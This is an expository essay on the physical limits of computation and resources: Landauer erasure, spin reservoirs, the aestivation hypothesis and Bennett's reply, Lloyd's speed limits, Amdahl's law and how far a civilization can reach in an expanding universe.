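Vaccaro and Barnett apply the result to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary device that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, creating a temperature difference that can drive an engine. The usual objection is that the demon must eventually erase its record of the molecules, which takes at least as much work as the engine produced. If the demon erases the record with a reservoir of spins instead, it keeps the work. Kelvin's axiom seems to rule out getting work from a single heat bath this way, but Vaccaro and Barnett argue that Kelvin had only heat reservoirs in mind. Total entropy still rises because the spin reservoir becomes more random.

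They acknowledge that building all this would be hard, especially with a large reservoir. Any stray magnetic field gives the up and down spin states slightly different energies, so erasure again takes a little energy. The agent also has to finish before the spins reach thermal equilibrium with their surroundings. I don't think these difficulties undermine their main point that no law of physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit.

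A more serious doubt is where the ordered spins would come from. Sandberg and his co-authors accept that a reservoir of them could be used to erase bits, but add that making one presumably takes work unless someone finds an untapped one in nature.

### Exact exchange rates

Physicists can also say precisely in what sense free energy is a resource. A resource theory lists the operations an agent may perform without limit and treats anything those operations can't make as a resource. *The Resource Theory of Quantum States Out of Thermal Equilibrium* (Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues, 2011) allows the agent to bring in anything already in equilibrium at the temperature of the surroundings, apply any reversible operation that conserves energy, and throw things away. These operations alone yield no work. Under these rules, anything hotter, colder or more orderly than equilibrium is a resource.

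Their main theorem is about converting very many copies of one state into copies of another. Write F for a state's free energy, which is its average energy minus T times its entropy, and F₀ for the free energy at equilibrium. The best rate at which an agent can turn copies of A into copies of B is

(F(A) − F₀) / (F(B) − F₀)

If A is three units above equilibrium and B is one unit above it, an agent can convert a million copies of A into about three million copies of B, and back again, with negligible loss. If a better rate existed in either direction, the agent could convert back and forth and end up with more than it started with.

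This strongly supports the exchangeable reading, within limits. The theorem assumes that the agent has complete control over every particle and unlimited time, and Brandão and colleagues do not try to restrict it to realistic operations. Schrödinger's coal therefore has a high value on this scale whether or not anyone can digest it. Some conversions also need a small amount of quantum superposition between different energies, though the amount needed per copy approaches zero as the number of copies grows.

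### One copy and a million copies

The theorem fails for single small systems, such as one with two states of equal energy that is in the first state with probability 3/4 and in the second with probability 1/4. Its entropy is about 0.81 bit and its maximum is 1 bit, so it holds about 0.19 bit of negentropy, equivalent to 5.4 × 10⁻²² joules at 300 K.

In a long row of n such systems, close to a quarter will almost certainly be in the second state. About 2 to the power 0.81n of the 2ⁿ possible rows are like this, so a reversible operation can map each of them to a row that ends in 0.19n zeros. A million copies of the system therefore yield about 189,000 blank bits, and roughly that many blank bits are enough to make a million copies.

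With only one copy, the agent can't be certain of gaining anything. The copy could be in either of its two states, and any freely available helper system whose states all have the same energy is equally likely to be in each of them. Every joint state of the copy and the helper is therefore possible. A reversible operation only rearranges these joint states, so it can't make any of them impossible.

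Making one copy takes more than 0.19 bit. Suppose the agent has a system with six possible arrangements and knows it is in one of four equally likely ones. It can label three of those four "first state", and label the fourth "second state" together with the two empty ones. The two states then have exactly the required probabilities, 3/4 and 1/4. Knowing that two of the six arrangements are empty is worth log₂(6/4), or about 0.58 bit. The agent can't start with less, because half of the arrangements must hold three quarters of the probability, so at most two thirds of them can be occupied. Gour and colleagues prove both results in general for systems whose arrangements all have the same energy.

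Gour and colleagues show that if one copy cannot be guaranteed to yield any blank bits, no number of copies can. The figure of 189,000 bits therefore depends on accepting a small chance of failure. If that chance is one in a million, a million copies still yield about 185,000 blank bits, but a hundred copies yield fewer than two, compared with nineteen at the bulk rate.

Horodecki and Oppenheim (2011), in *Fundamental limitations for quantum and nanoscale thermodynamics*, found the same gap in systems whose states differ in energy. A small system has one free energy that gives the work an agent can reliably get out of it, and another, usually larger, that gives the work needed to make it. The ordinary free energy lies between them. The gap is a physical limit that no agent can remove.

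Two quantities are still not enough to determine whether every conversion is possible. Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues (2013), in *The second laws of quantum thermodynamics*, let the agent borrow any equipment, provided the agent returns it unchanged. They found a family of free energies, one for each number α from zero upwards, none of which may rise. In the example, the copy's negentropy is 0 bits for α = 0, 0.19 for α = 1 (the ordinary free energy), 0.32 for α = 2, and 0.58 as α grows without limit. A single copy therefore can't become a nine-state system with one state certainly empty. That system has only 0.17 bits at α = 1, less than the copy's 0.19, but it also has 0.17 bits at α = 0, where the copy has none.

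How closely the agent must restore the equipment to its original state also matters. If only small enough changes are allowed, the ordinary free energy is again the only test. Under a looser standard, an agent can "embezzle" work from a large piece of equipment while leaving it almost unchanged.

### Several currencies and large stores

All these results assume that energy is the only conserved quantity in play. An agent that also has a spin reservoir can split the bill. Croucher, Bedkihal and Vaccaro (2016), in *Discrete fluctuations in memory erasure without energy cost*, note that erasure can carry a cost in energy and in spin at once. The second law then requires, for each bit,

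Q/kT + γJ ≥ ln 2

where Q is the heat that goes into the bath, J is the angular momentum that goes into the spin reservoir, and γ measures how strongly the reservoir's spins line up. With one spin in five pointing up, each ħ added to the reservoir raises its entropy by two bits. At 300 K, it can therefore replace up to 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. The two currencies do have an exchange rate, but it depends on the state of both reservoirs, and free energy alone no longer measures how much an agent can do.

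For large stores, most of this makes little difference. The gap between the two amounts, as a fraction of the total, shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of parts. The two tanks of water contain about 7 × 10²⁷ molecules, so the gap is around one part in 10¹⁴. Brandão and colleagues make an exception for large systems whose parts affect each other over long distances, for which the ordinary second law holds only on average. Gravity is a long-range force, so the general result may not apply to a star, but the nuclear forces that make its hydrogen a fuel have a very short range. Ordered spins would matter to an agent that found a large natural supply, but nobody has reported one.

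## Waiting for a colder universe to compute

An agent can erase more bits with the same amount of free energy if it works somewhere colder. The background radiation left over from the early universe is now at about 3 K, and it keeps cooling as the universe expands. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) argues that a civilization with a great deal to compute should therefore gather its fuel, shut almost everything down and wait for more than a trillion years. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer, and offers it as an explanation for why astronomers see no sign of older civilizations.

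Citing Bostrom, they assume that more resources help with nearly any goal. They also assume that the amount of information an agent can store and process is a good measure of how much it could achieve. A civilization that values happiness would run as many happy minds as it could, and one that values knowledge would use its computers for research. Both would want as much computation as possible from each joule.

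### Why a stored joule might gain value

In the far future the universe will expand exponentially, so the background temperature will halve at regular intervals. The dates in the paper imply an interval of 10 to 14 billion years. The Landauer limit falls in proportion to the temperature, so each halving doubles the number of bits a joule can erase. At 3 K, a joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²² bits.

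The doubling eventually stops. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so every observer has a horizon, a distance beyond which no signal can ever reach them. In theory, this horizon emits radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The background will cool to that temperature in about 1.4 × 10¹² years and then stop cooling. Erasing a bit will then take 10³⁰ times less work than it does today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that converting the Earth's mass to energy would then power more computation than converting the whole observable universe would now.

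Without this lowest temperature, a civilization could always do better by waiting longer, so it would never use its energy. The paper calls this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The lowest temperature also sets a minimum energy for each erasure, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of them. It might make sense to start earlier, at about 10⁻⁸ K, which the background will reach in some 270 billion years, because below that temperature most memory errors come from quantum tunnelling, and further cooling does little to prevent them.

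Computing now and throughout the cooling would waste fuel, since a joule erases only half as many bits at twice the temperature. Sandberg and colleagues also doubt that impatience would be much of an obstacle, because a civilization of minds running on computers could switch itself off and experience the trillion years as an instant.

### Spending the store takes time

A computer also heats itself. If a civilization fills a sphere of radius r and uses power P, the waste heat has to leave through the surface, and the sphere settles at a temperature of

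T = [P/(4πσr²) + T₀⁴]^(1/4)

where T₀ is the final temperature of the sky and σ is the constant that relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. Take a sphere with a radius of 160 million light years, about the size of a supercluster of galaxies. Using a single watt would keep it at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K, about 10¹⁹ times the temperature of the sky around it.

When its own heat dominates, the computer's temperature rises as the fourth root of its power. An agent with a store of energy E and a deadline t does best to spend evenly, at P = E/t. The number of erasures is E/(kT ln 2), which is then proportional to

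E^(3/4) × t^(1/4)

Doubling the number of erasures therefore takes sixteen times as long. Extra energy also helps, but with diminishing returns. By the same formula, ten times the energy allows only 5.6 times as many erasures by a fixed deadline, because the agent has to use the energy faster and so works at a higher temperature.

Sandberg and colleagues consider three ways a civilization could use the ordinary matter of a supercluster, assuming it can convert all of that matter into energy, about 1.8 × 10⁶² joules.

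| Working temperature | Time to spend the store | Bits erased | Gain over erasing at 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 4 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 2 × 10⁹³ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10¹³² years | about 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for the first case, but its formula and inputs give 2.5 × 10⁹⁰. The time in the last row follows from the paper's estimate that, at 10⁻³⁰ K, the sphere would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit.

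These times matter because protons may decay, which would destroy the computer and its fuel. Sandberg and colleagues mention 10³³ and 10³⁴ years as possible deadlines. Under either deadline, waiting would increase the computation possible with the supercluster's fuel by a factor of less than a million. The multiplier of 10³⁰ is the reduction in the energy needed for a single erasure, and a civilization with a large store of energy and a deadline could do hardly any erasures that efficiently. The comparison with the Earth has the same problem. Using the Earth's energy evenly over 10³³ years, even with a surface the size of the supercluster's to radiate heat from, gains a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁰, while matching the observable universe would take a gain of 10²⁸.

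Radiation at such temperatures might also behave differently than the formula assumes. Bennett and colleagues point out that a tiny mass for the photon, the particle of light, would begin to matter in such cold. Experiments have not ruled out a mass of up to 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts, which corresponds to a temperature of about 10⁻¹⁴ K, far above the lowest of these temperatures.

### Where the erased bits go

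Bennett and colleagues accept that the sky is cooling and that erasing a bit into it takes kT ln 2 of energy, but they object that nobody has to erase bits into the sky. Before replying, they summarized the argument for waiting, and Sandberg confirmed that the summary was fair.

Bennett and colleagues then built a model in which the argument works. The model has a memory full of random bits, a machine that erases them, a bath that cools over time, and a reservoir that supplies work. Waiting helps only if the reservoir is very unusual. It must be able to deliver a huge amount of work while having almost no room for entropy, so that the bath is the only place left to put the entropy from the erased bits. Bennett and colleagues think Sandberg and colleagues made this assumption without noticing, by treating all of a store's energy as free energy.

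Real stores are different because today's universe is full of things that are out of equilibrium with each other and can still absorb entropy, like the hot and cold tanks of water. Erasing a bit with them always uses one bit of negentropy, however cold the sky is.

It may seem that an agent who erases bits this way still gives up the far larger number it could have erased by waiting. Suppose it has a battery holding one joule and a large block of rock at 3 K, sealed off from the sky. It uses the joule today to erase 3.5 × 10²² bits, and the entropy goes into the rock. The joule is now heat in the rock. When the sky has cooled to 3 × 10⁻⁸ K, the agent runs an engine between the rock and the sky, which turns all but a hundred-millionth of that joule back into work. In general, if Q is the energy, T₁ the temperature of the rock and T₂ the later temperature of the sky, the agent erases

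- Q/(kT₁ ln 2) bits now, and
- (Q/k ln 2)(1/T₂ − 1/T₁) bits later.

These add up to Q/(kT₂ ln 2), exactly as many as if the agent had left the battery alone and done all its erasing at the end.

A joule can erase more bits in a colder universe, as Sandberg and colleagues say, but an agent can compute today and still get that benefit if it keeps the heat instead of letting it escape into the 3 K sky. In his Overcoming Bias post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson compares the store to savings that one can use at any time "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

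The reply also addresses a second reason to wait. Computers make fewer errors when they are cold, and Sandberg and colleagues wrote that cooling a machine below its surroundings uses up free energy. Bennett and colleagues answer that an ideal refrigerator moves negentropy around without using it up. A battery can power the refrigerator as it cools one body and heats another, and an engine running between the two bodies can later recharge the battery. An agent that needs a cold computer can therefore make one now instead of waiting.

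Sandberg still tied erasure to energy in Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024). He said that a region of space and time contains a certain amount of energy, so its inhabitants can erase only a certain number of bits over its whole history. Apart from stores such as ordered spins, this is compatible with the reply, because it limits the total number of erasures but not when they happen. He also mentioned blank memory as a resource for erasure. Blank memory doesn't gain value as the universe cools, since a blank bit can replace only one unwanted bit, whether it is used now or in a trillion years.

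### Greedy and patient strategies

Waiting does help once everything an agent controls has reached the same temperature, T_R, so that no engine can run between any two parts. The agent can still run an engine between this reservoir and a colder sky.

If the reservoir gives up C joules for each degree it cools, and the sky is at temperature T, an ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of each joule of heat into work. The fraction shrinks as the reservoir cools. Adding up the work until the reservoir is as cold as the sky gives

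W = CT(β − 1 − ln β)

where β is the starting ratio of T_R to T. Each erasure takes kT ln 2, so the number of bits the agent can erase is

N = (C / k ln 2)(β − 1 − ln β)

The first term, β, is what the reservoir's heat would yield if all of it were work. The 1 stands for the heat still in the reservoir at the end. The logarithm accounts for the energy lost in carrying away the entropy the reservoir already contained.

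The second bracket is 94.4 for β = 100 and 992.1 for β = 1000, so an agent that waits for the sky to become ten times colder erases about 10.5 times as many bits.

Bennett and colleagues compare two strategies. A "greedy" civilization runs its engine whenever the reservoir is warmer than the sky. If it starts at β = 100, it immediately collects 94.4 units of C/(k ln 2), which leaves its reservoir as cold as the sky. Each time the sky cools by another 1%, the civilization can run the engine again, but it gains only 0.00005 units. The sky becomes ten times colder after about 230 such steps, which together add about 0.01 units. Smaller steps add even less. A "patient" civilization leaves the reservoir alone until the sky is ten times colder and then collects all 992.1 units.

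The greedy civilization does badly because it released its heat when the sky was relatively warm. Sandberg and colleagues had this situation in mind, and Bennett and colleagues agree with their conclusion in this case. The formula assumes that C is constant, which isn't true of real solids near absolute zero. But when the sky is much colder than the reservoir, the result depends mostly on the total heat divided by the sky's temperature, so the patient civilization still does far better.

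According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilization has a reason to delay erasing information only once it controls all the matter it can reach, has stopped that matter from leaking heat to the sky, and has used up every difference within it, such as differences in temperature. That point is a very long way off, because stars are still hot and planets are cold.

### Using rock and empty space to store entropy

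Even a civilization with an exhausted reservoir can put off waiting if it has some spare matter. It builds a large, empty, insulated container. The space inside fills with radiation at the temperature of the sky, which makes the container a second reservoir, colder than the first. An engine running between the two can power more erasures, and the entropy goes into the trapped radiation. The container keeps the heat, so the civilization loses nothing by acting early. It can repeat this with new containers until it runs out of matter.

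The containers would have to be enormous. A cubic kilometre of radiation at 3 K holds about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits of entropy, and a kilogram of water takes in about 500,000 times as much entropy when it warms by one degree near room temperature. Bennett and colleagues don't estimate how much insulated wall a gram of matter could make, so it is hard to say how far this method could replace waiting.

Inert matter is worth having. Brandão and colleagues treat anything at the temperature of its surroundings as free, but this no longer holds if the surroundings are going to get colder. A rock at 3 K has no free energy today, but it will be a hot reservoir when the sky is at 0.03 K. Until then, an agent could use it to build a container. An agent can therefore use plentiful matter to save time, or wait if it has little. The Bit Universe could not represent this exchange between two basic resources.

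Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky gives a civilization an additional incentive to take over as much of the universe as it can, including parts that contain no usable energy, such as cold, dead rock. Their reply gives stronger support to the claim that agents would gather resources than Sandberg and colleagues' original argument, in which energy gains value if it is left alone.

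Some places may already be colder than the sky. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that the largest black holes could absorb waste heat. A black hole with the mass of a billion suns has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K, which the cosmic background won't reach for another 520 billion years. But the black hole's surface is small compared with a supercluster's, so to radiate even one watt into it, a civilization would have to release the heat at roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵ K. That is still about 100,000 times colder than today's sky, so an agent that could shield its radiators from everything else would have much less reason to wait.

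### Costs that fall with temperature and costs that don't

Sandberg and colleagues thought their conclusion depended on computation. If a civilization could turn energy "straight into value without computation", they wrote, the value it got from that energy would no longer depend on temperature. Bennett and colleagues say nothing in the physics is specific to computation. The reasons for and against waiting would be the same for a civilization that wants to arrange matter into a galaxy-sized work of art, if friction is the main energy loss it can't avoid.

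Some projects take less work in the cold, but others don't. In the same interview, Sandberg describes mining and recycling as sorting, because both separate one kind of atom from the rest, and sorting reduces entropy. Separating a mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ atoms) that contains two isotopes in equal amounts takes at least 1.7 kilojoules at 300 K but only 17 joules at 3 K. Lifting a one-tonne car by 120 metres takes about 1.2 megajoules at any temperature. Waiting would therefore save work for a civilization that wants a monument of sorted atoms, but not for one that wants to raise heavy blocks.

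The builder of the second monument can still benefit from a colder sky. Friction turns some of the builder's work into heat, but if the builder stores that heat in a reservoir at 3 K, an engine can turn almost all of it back into work once the sky is cold enough. In this sense Bennett and colleagues are right about construction, because the builder can start today and recover the friction losses later.

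### Keeping the store

All of this assumes that no heat leaks. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that some heat always escapes, so an agent that erased bits at a high temperature would lose some of the later benefit. One reply was that erasing a bit uses the same amount of negentropy no matter when the agent does it. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the later benefit depends on retaining the heat for hundreds of billions of years. A bare surface at 3 K facing a much colder sky radiates about 145 joules per square metre each year. Hydrogen loses nothing comparable in the cold, so an agent with poor insulation has a practical reason to leave its fuel unburned. Bennett and colleagues list the limits of insulation among the problems they did not address.

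Fuel can also run down if nobody looks after it. The same commenter pointed out that a civilization that doesn't capture starlight now is unlikely to recover it later. The seriousness of this loss depends on technology. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime, so a civilization that can convert matter entirely into energy could let the stars burn and lose little. One that can only fuse light elements would be losing the fuel it needs. Sandberg gave 80,000 Hours the example of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen useful for fusion. Most of it formed in the Big Bang, and it is now being consumed.

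A sleeping civilization would also have to defend what it owns. Sandberg and colleagues propose leaving automatic systems on guard, with spare copies in case some fail. Hanson thinks the need to watch for attackers would keep a civilization fairly active. He adds that it should start computing as soon as possible, because computing slowly saves negentropy. An early start would matter little if the deadline is 10³³ years away, because starting a trillion years earlier would increase the time available by only about one part in 10²¹.

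The expansion of the universe cools the sky, but it also carries other galaxies away. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that other clusters of galaxies will be out of reach in a few hundred billion years. A civilization that wants to use their matter has to collect it, or at least set off for it, long before the sky is at its coldest.

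## A computer the size of a galaxy supercluster

An agent's final goal could be a calculation, such as proving a particular theorem or computing as many digits of pi as possible. Such an agent needs to build only a computer, and whether every further unit of resources helps depends on the calculation. An agent computing digits of pi could use a whole supercluster of galaxies. But an agent that looks for a proof by checking every string of symbols could check strings only about fifteen symbols longer with a supercluster than with the Earth.

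### How fast a kilogram can compute

The Landauer limit concerns erased bits. A separate limit applies to every change of state, including reversible ones. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least

t = h/4E

to reach a state that a measurement can tell apart from the first with certainty. Here h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

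The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. If pₙ is the weight of the component with energy Eₙ, the overlap between the state now and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h)

Two states are perfectly distinguishable when their overlap S is zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component shows that Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S. When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

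A system that flips between two states can therefore make up to 4E/h changes a second. The limit is half that for a system that runs through a long sequence of different states, so an extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) used the faster rate to estimate that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits if all its mass served as energy for logic. Its memory would resemble a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin. If one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would release heat at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimated 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Reilly and Lloyd point out that today's computers are much slower,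 partly because each logic gate moves millions of electrons.

Energy alone doesn't cap a computer's speed. The theorem limits how often a machine can reach a fully distinguishable state, but a calculation needn't do that at every step. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum machine whose state at any moment is spread over many successive steps. The machine can finish a calculation of any length while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states, so there is no upper limit on its steps per second per unit of energy. However, it needs at least one more quantum bit for every step. Jordan concludes that a real cap must also depend on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel. Lloyd's figures are therefore estimates for machines that compute in the usual way, one distinguishable state after another.

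For those machines, Lloyd shows that the total number of operations doesn't depend on the design. Splitting the energy among a thousand logic gates, for example, makes each gate a thousand times slower. Twice the matter would therefore always be twice as good for an agent that wanted operations for their own sake, but an agent that wants a particular answer may get much less from the same matter.

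### Trying every possibility

Suppose an agent wants the key to an encrypted message and knows no better method than trying every key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a machine with time for M tests can search all keys of up to log₂ M bits. Multiplying the hardware by K adds only log₂ K bits to the longest key length it can search.

Sandberg and colleagues put the mass of a 100-megaparsec supercluster at 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms, about 5.5 × 10²² times the mass of the Earth. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter and using a thousand operations per key, could try every 230-bit encryption key in a year. A computer with the mass of the supercluster could try every 306-bit key in the same time. The gain is only about 76 bits because each additional bit doubles the number of keys. Someone encrypting a message could cancel this advantage by making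 the key ten bytes longer.

About 85% of the supercluster's mass is dark matter, which Sandberg and colleagues think may be useful as fuel but not for building computers. Planets and other condensed matter make up only about a hundred-thousandth of the total. An agent that could use only this condensed matter would still extend the search by 59 bits, about 16 fewer than if it could use all the mass.

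Searching for a proof works the same way. If the agent writes proofs in an alphabet of 32 symbols, each extra symbol multiplies the number of candidates by 32, which adds five bits. The 76 bits therefore let it search proofs about fifteen symbols longer. Searching for 10³³ years instead of one adds only another 110 bits.

Quantum computers could search longer keys, but they wouldn't make the extra hardware more valuable. In 1996, Lov Grover published a method that finds one item among N in roughly √N steps, so a single quantum computer could search keys about twice as long as an ordinary computer could in the same number of steps. If K quantum computers divide a search and run for the same length of time, they cover K times as many keys as one of them would in that time, so the supercluster again adds 76 bits to the key length.

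Exhaustive search fits the unlimited reading of the claim, since more hardware always extends the search. But each additional bit doubles the hardware required, so an agent with any other use for its matter would soon stop using more of it for the search.

### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Many calculations contain steps that depend on the result of an earlier step. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how strongly these steps limit the speedup from extra processors.

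Suppose a calculation takes one unit of time on one processor, and a fraction s of it consists of steps that must follow one another. N processors can share the rest equally, so the calculation takes

s + (1 − s)/N

and the gain in speed is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches 1/s. If 1% of the work is sequential, a hundred processors make the calculation about 50 times faster and ten thousand make it about 99 times faster, but no number of processors makes it 100 times faster. Once the agent has ten thousand processors, filling a supercluster with more of them would cut the running time by less than 1%.

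Another computer scientist, John Gustafson, replied in 1988 that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems. If the sequential part stays the same while the rest of the work grows with the number of processors, the work finished per hour grows almost in proportion to the hardware. This argument applies to the agent that wants digits of pi, because it can always compute more of them, but not to an agent that wants only one proof.

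Amdahl's formula also assumes that each processor's speed is fixed. Under Lloyd's limit, an agent could make sequential steps faster by concentrating energy in fewer gates. But the gates have to exchange signals, and in Lloyd's one-litre computer a signal takes about ten billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to flip. A smaller computer is therefore better for sequential work. Lloyd considers the extreme case of a black hole, where a bit takes about as long to flip as a signal takes to travel round the hole. He doesn't claim that anyone could build such a computer, or that black holes can definitely compute.

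The radius of a black hole is proportional to its mass, so a heavier one would take longer for each step of a computation. A black hole with the mass of the supercluster would have a radius of about 52,000 light years, and a signal would take about 160,000 years to travel around to the far side. An agent with sequential work would be better off with a small, fast computer, using the rest of its matter as fuel. The extra fuel would let the calculation run for longer, but wouldn't make each step faster.

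Gravity may slow sequential work even further. For a kilogram of matter, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives limits about a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel work, in which many parts run at once, and about a billion times lower for sequential work.

### Signals across a supercluster

A message takes 326 million years to cross a supercluster 100 megaparsecs wide. If every part of the computer had to learn the result of each step before the next could begin, it could complete about 3 × 10²⁵ steps in the 10³⁴ years that Sandberg and colleagues allow before protons decay. An ordinary processor running at three billion steps a second completes about as many in the time a message takes to cross the supercluster once.

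Sandberg and colleagues think the delay matters little, because so little would be happening outside the computer that a slow civilization would miss almost nothing. But they expect it to affect some values more than others. A civilization that wants many happy minds could run them all in parallel without waiting for distant news. One with more "serial" values, for which the whole civilization must be up to date before anything else can happen, would have to wait for signals to cross the computer before each step.

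The estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ steps also assumes that the supercluster stays together, which it probably wouldn't. Sandberg and colleagues quote a rule that gravity can hold together a structure with a radius of r megaparsecs only if its mass is more than about 3r³ trillion suns. A supercluster with a radius of 50 megaparsecs would need 3.75 × 10¹⁷ suns, but this one has only about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, so the expansion of the universe would pull it apart. They also cite an estimate that typical clusters will be isolated from one another in about 120 billion years, which is enough time for fewer than 400 crossings. To keep its computer together for longer, the civilization would have to move the parts closer to one another.

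Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much matter a civilization could bring in from even further away. It would first have to reach each galaxy, which is receding, and then throw some of the galaxy's mass outwards at high speed to move the rest inwards. Under ideal conditions, 7.7% of the reachable mass would arrive. The supercluster would then contain about 2,700 times as much matter as before, enough to extend an exhaustive search by another 11 bits.

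### Goals that need contact and goals that don't

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how much of the universe a civilization could ever reach. Even light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies are within that distance, and roughly three of them leave it every year. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already too far away for anyone on Earth to affect, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

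Getting an answer back is harder than sending a spacecraft out. A signal can make the return journey only from galaxies within half the distance, which is an eighth of the volume. After about 150 billion years, groups of galaxies that gravity doesn't bind together will no longer be able to exchange signals at all. Ord's figures imply very different limits for different goals:

| What the goal requires | Galaxies within reach at the speed of light |
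|---|---|
| No contact between the parts | about 20 billion |
| One result sent back to the start | about 2 billion |
| Lasting contact between all the parts | 55 in our own group, or about 1,000 in the Virgo cluster |

Sandberg and colleagues draw the same distinction. A civilization that values knowledge shared by all its members gains little by settling beyond the largest group of galaxies it can hold together. But if it values happiness or beauty in each place for its own sake, it has a reason to keep expanding even though its settlements will eventually lose contact with one another. Some civilizations might even welcome the separation as protection against invaders.

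If a goal is made up of many independent local parts, the amount achieved grows almost in proportion to the resources available. A civilization that wants as many happy minds as possible can run twice as many with twice as many galaxies, because each settlement uses its own matter and energy and no mind has to wait for a result from another galaxy. Ord notes that the same strategy would maximize total computation, as long as nobody needs to combine the results.

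Even then, the civilization needs more than matter. Spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only about a thousandth as much matter, so better engines would be worth more than most of the galaxies it already has. It also has to keep distant settlements committed to the same goals. Ord warns that their values might drift over such long periods into something very different from the original aims. Since the settlements couldn't consult one another later, the founders would have to solve this problem before they left.

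A single calculation spread over many galaxies is less promising. Ord argues that the 2 billion galaxies able to send back an answer might add little to it. They would have to return their results within about 150 billion years, when the sky will still be about a billion times warmer than it will be in 500 billion years. Bennett and colleagues' objection to waiting doesn't help much here, because an agent that starts early still does most of its erasing after the sky has cooled. A calculation that erases very little would avoid the problem.

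Computing the digits of pi falls between these cases. The fastest known methods need only slightly more than twice the work for twice as many digits, but they combine intermediate results from the whole calculation, so the computers have to keep exchanging data. In the 1990s David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published a formula that gives the base 16 digits of pi from any position onwards without computing the earlier ones. Computers in separate galaxies could use it to work on separate stretches. However, the work for each digit grows roughly in proportion to its position, so twice as many digits would take about four times the work. Separate stretches would be enough for an agent that only wants the digits to exist somewhere, but one that wants to read them in order would need them in one place.

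### What a better algorithm could change

All these estimates of how much hardware helps assume a fixed method of calculation. A natural objection is that a capable agent would look for a better method, and that an apparent barrier in the problem may only be a weakness of the method.

A better method can extend a computer's reach more than a supercluster of extra matter. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number by trying possible divisors could take some 10³⁰⁰ attempts, too many even for a supercluster-sized computer. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method that would let a quantum computer find them in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of the number of digits. Even a much smaller improvement, such as reducing the work of a search from 2ⁿ steps to 2^(n/2), would let the Earth-sized computer handle keys of 460 bits instead of 230. That gain of 230 bits is three times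 the 76 bits gained by using the supercluster, and it takes no extra matter.

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that no such method exists:

- Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. An agent looking for a proof that doesn't exist might therefore search forever without finding out.
- If the only way to learn anything about a key is to test it, an ordinary computer has to try about half the keys on average, and no quantum method can do much better than Grover's. Real codes have internal structure that might provide a shortcut, so this proof doesn't guarantee that they are safe.
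- For a version of chess on boards of any size, no method of perfect play can keep the number of steps below a fixed power of the board's width. This says nothing about the ordinary board that Omohundro's chess robot uses, because the theorem is about what happens as boards keep getting larger.

Other barriers are conjectures. The best known is that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution to a "yes" case that quickly. Checking a proof is quick, so deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is a problem in NP. If P equalled NP and someone found a practical method, the agent could extend its search for proofs by far more than the fifteen symbols it gains from the supercluster. Most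 computer scientists think this won't happen. That the search takes exponential time is a stronger conjecture, which wouldn't follow from a proof that P and NP differ.

The limit on sequential work is partly proved and partly conjectured. Amdahl's formula is simple arithmetic once the sequential share of the work is known, but that share depends on the method, and another method may have a smaller one. Computer scientists conjecture that some problems in P have no method that parallel hardware can speed up dramatically. Cryptographers rely on a related conjecture when they encrypt a message so that decrypting it requires a long chain of squarings, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by a large number. Nobody knows a general way to skip steps, but anyone who knows the large number's prime factors can skip nearly all of them. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm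 could find those factors and so make the shortcut available.

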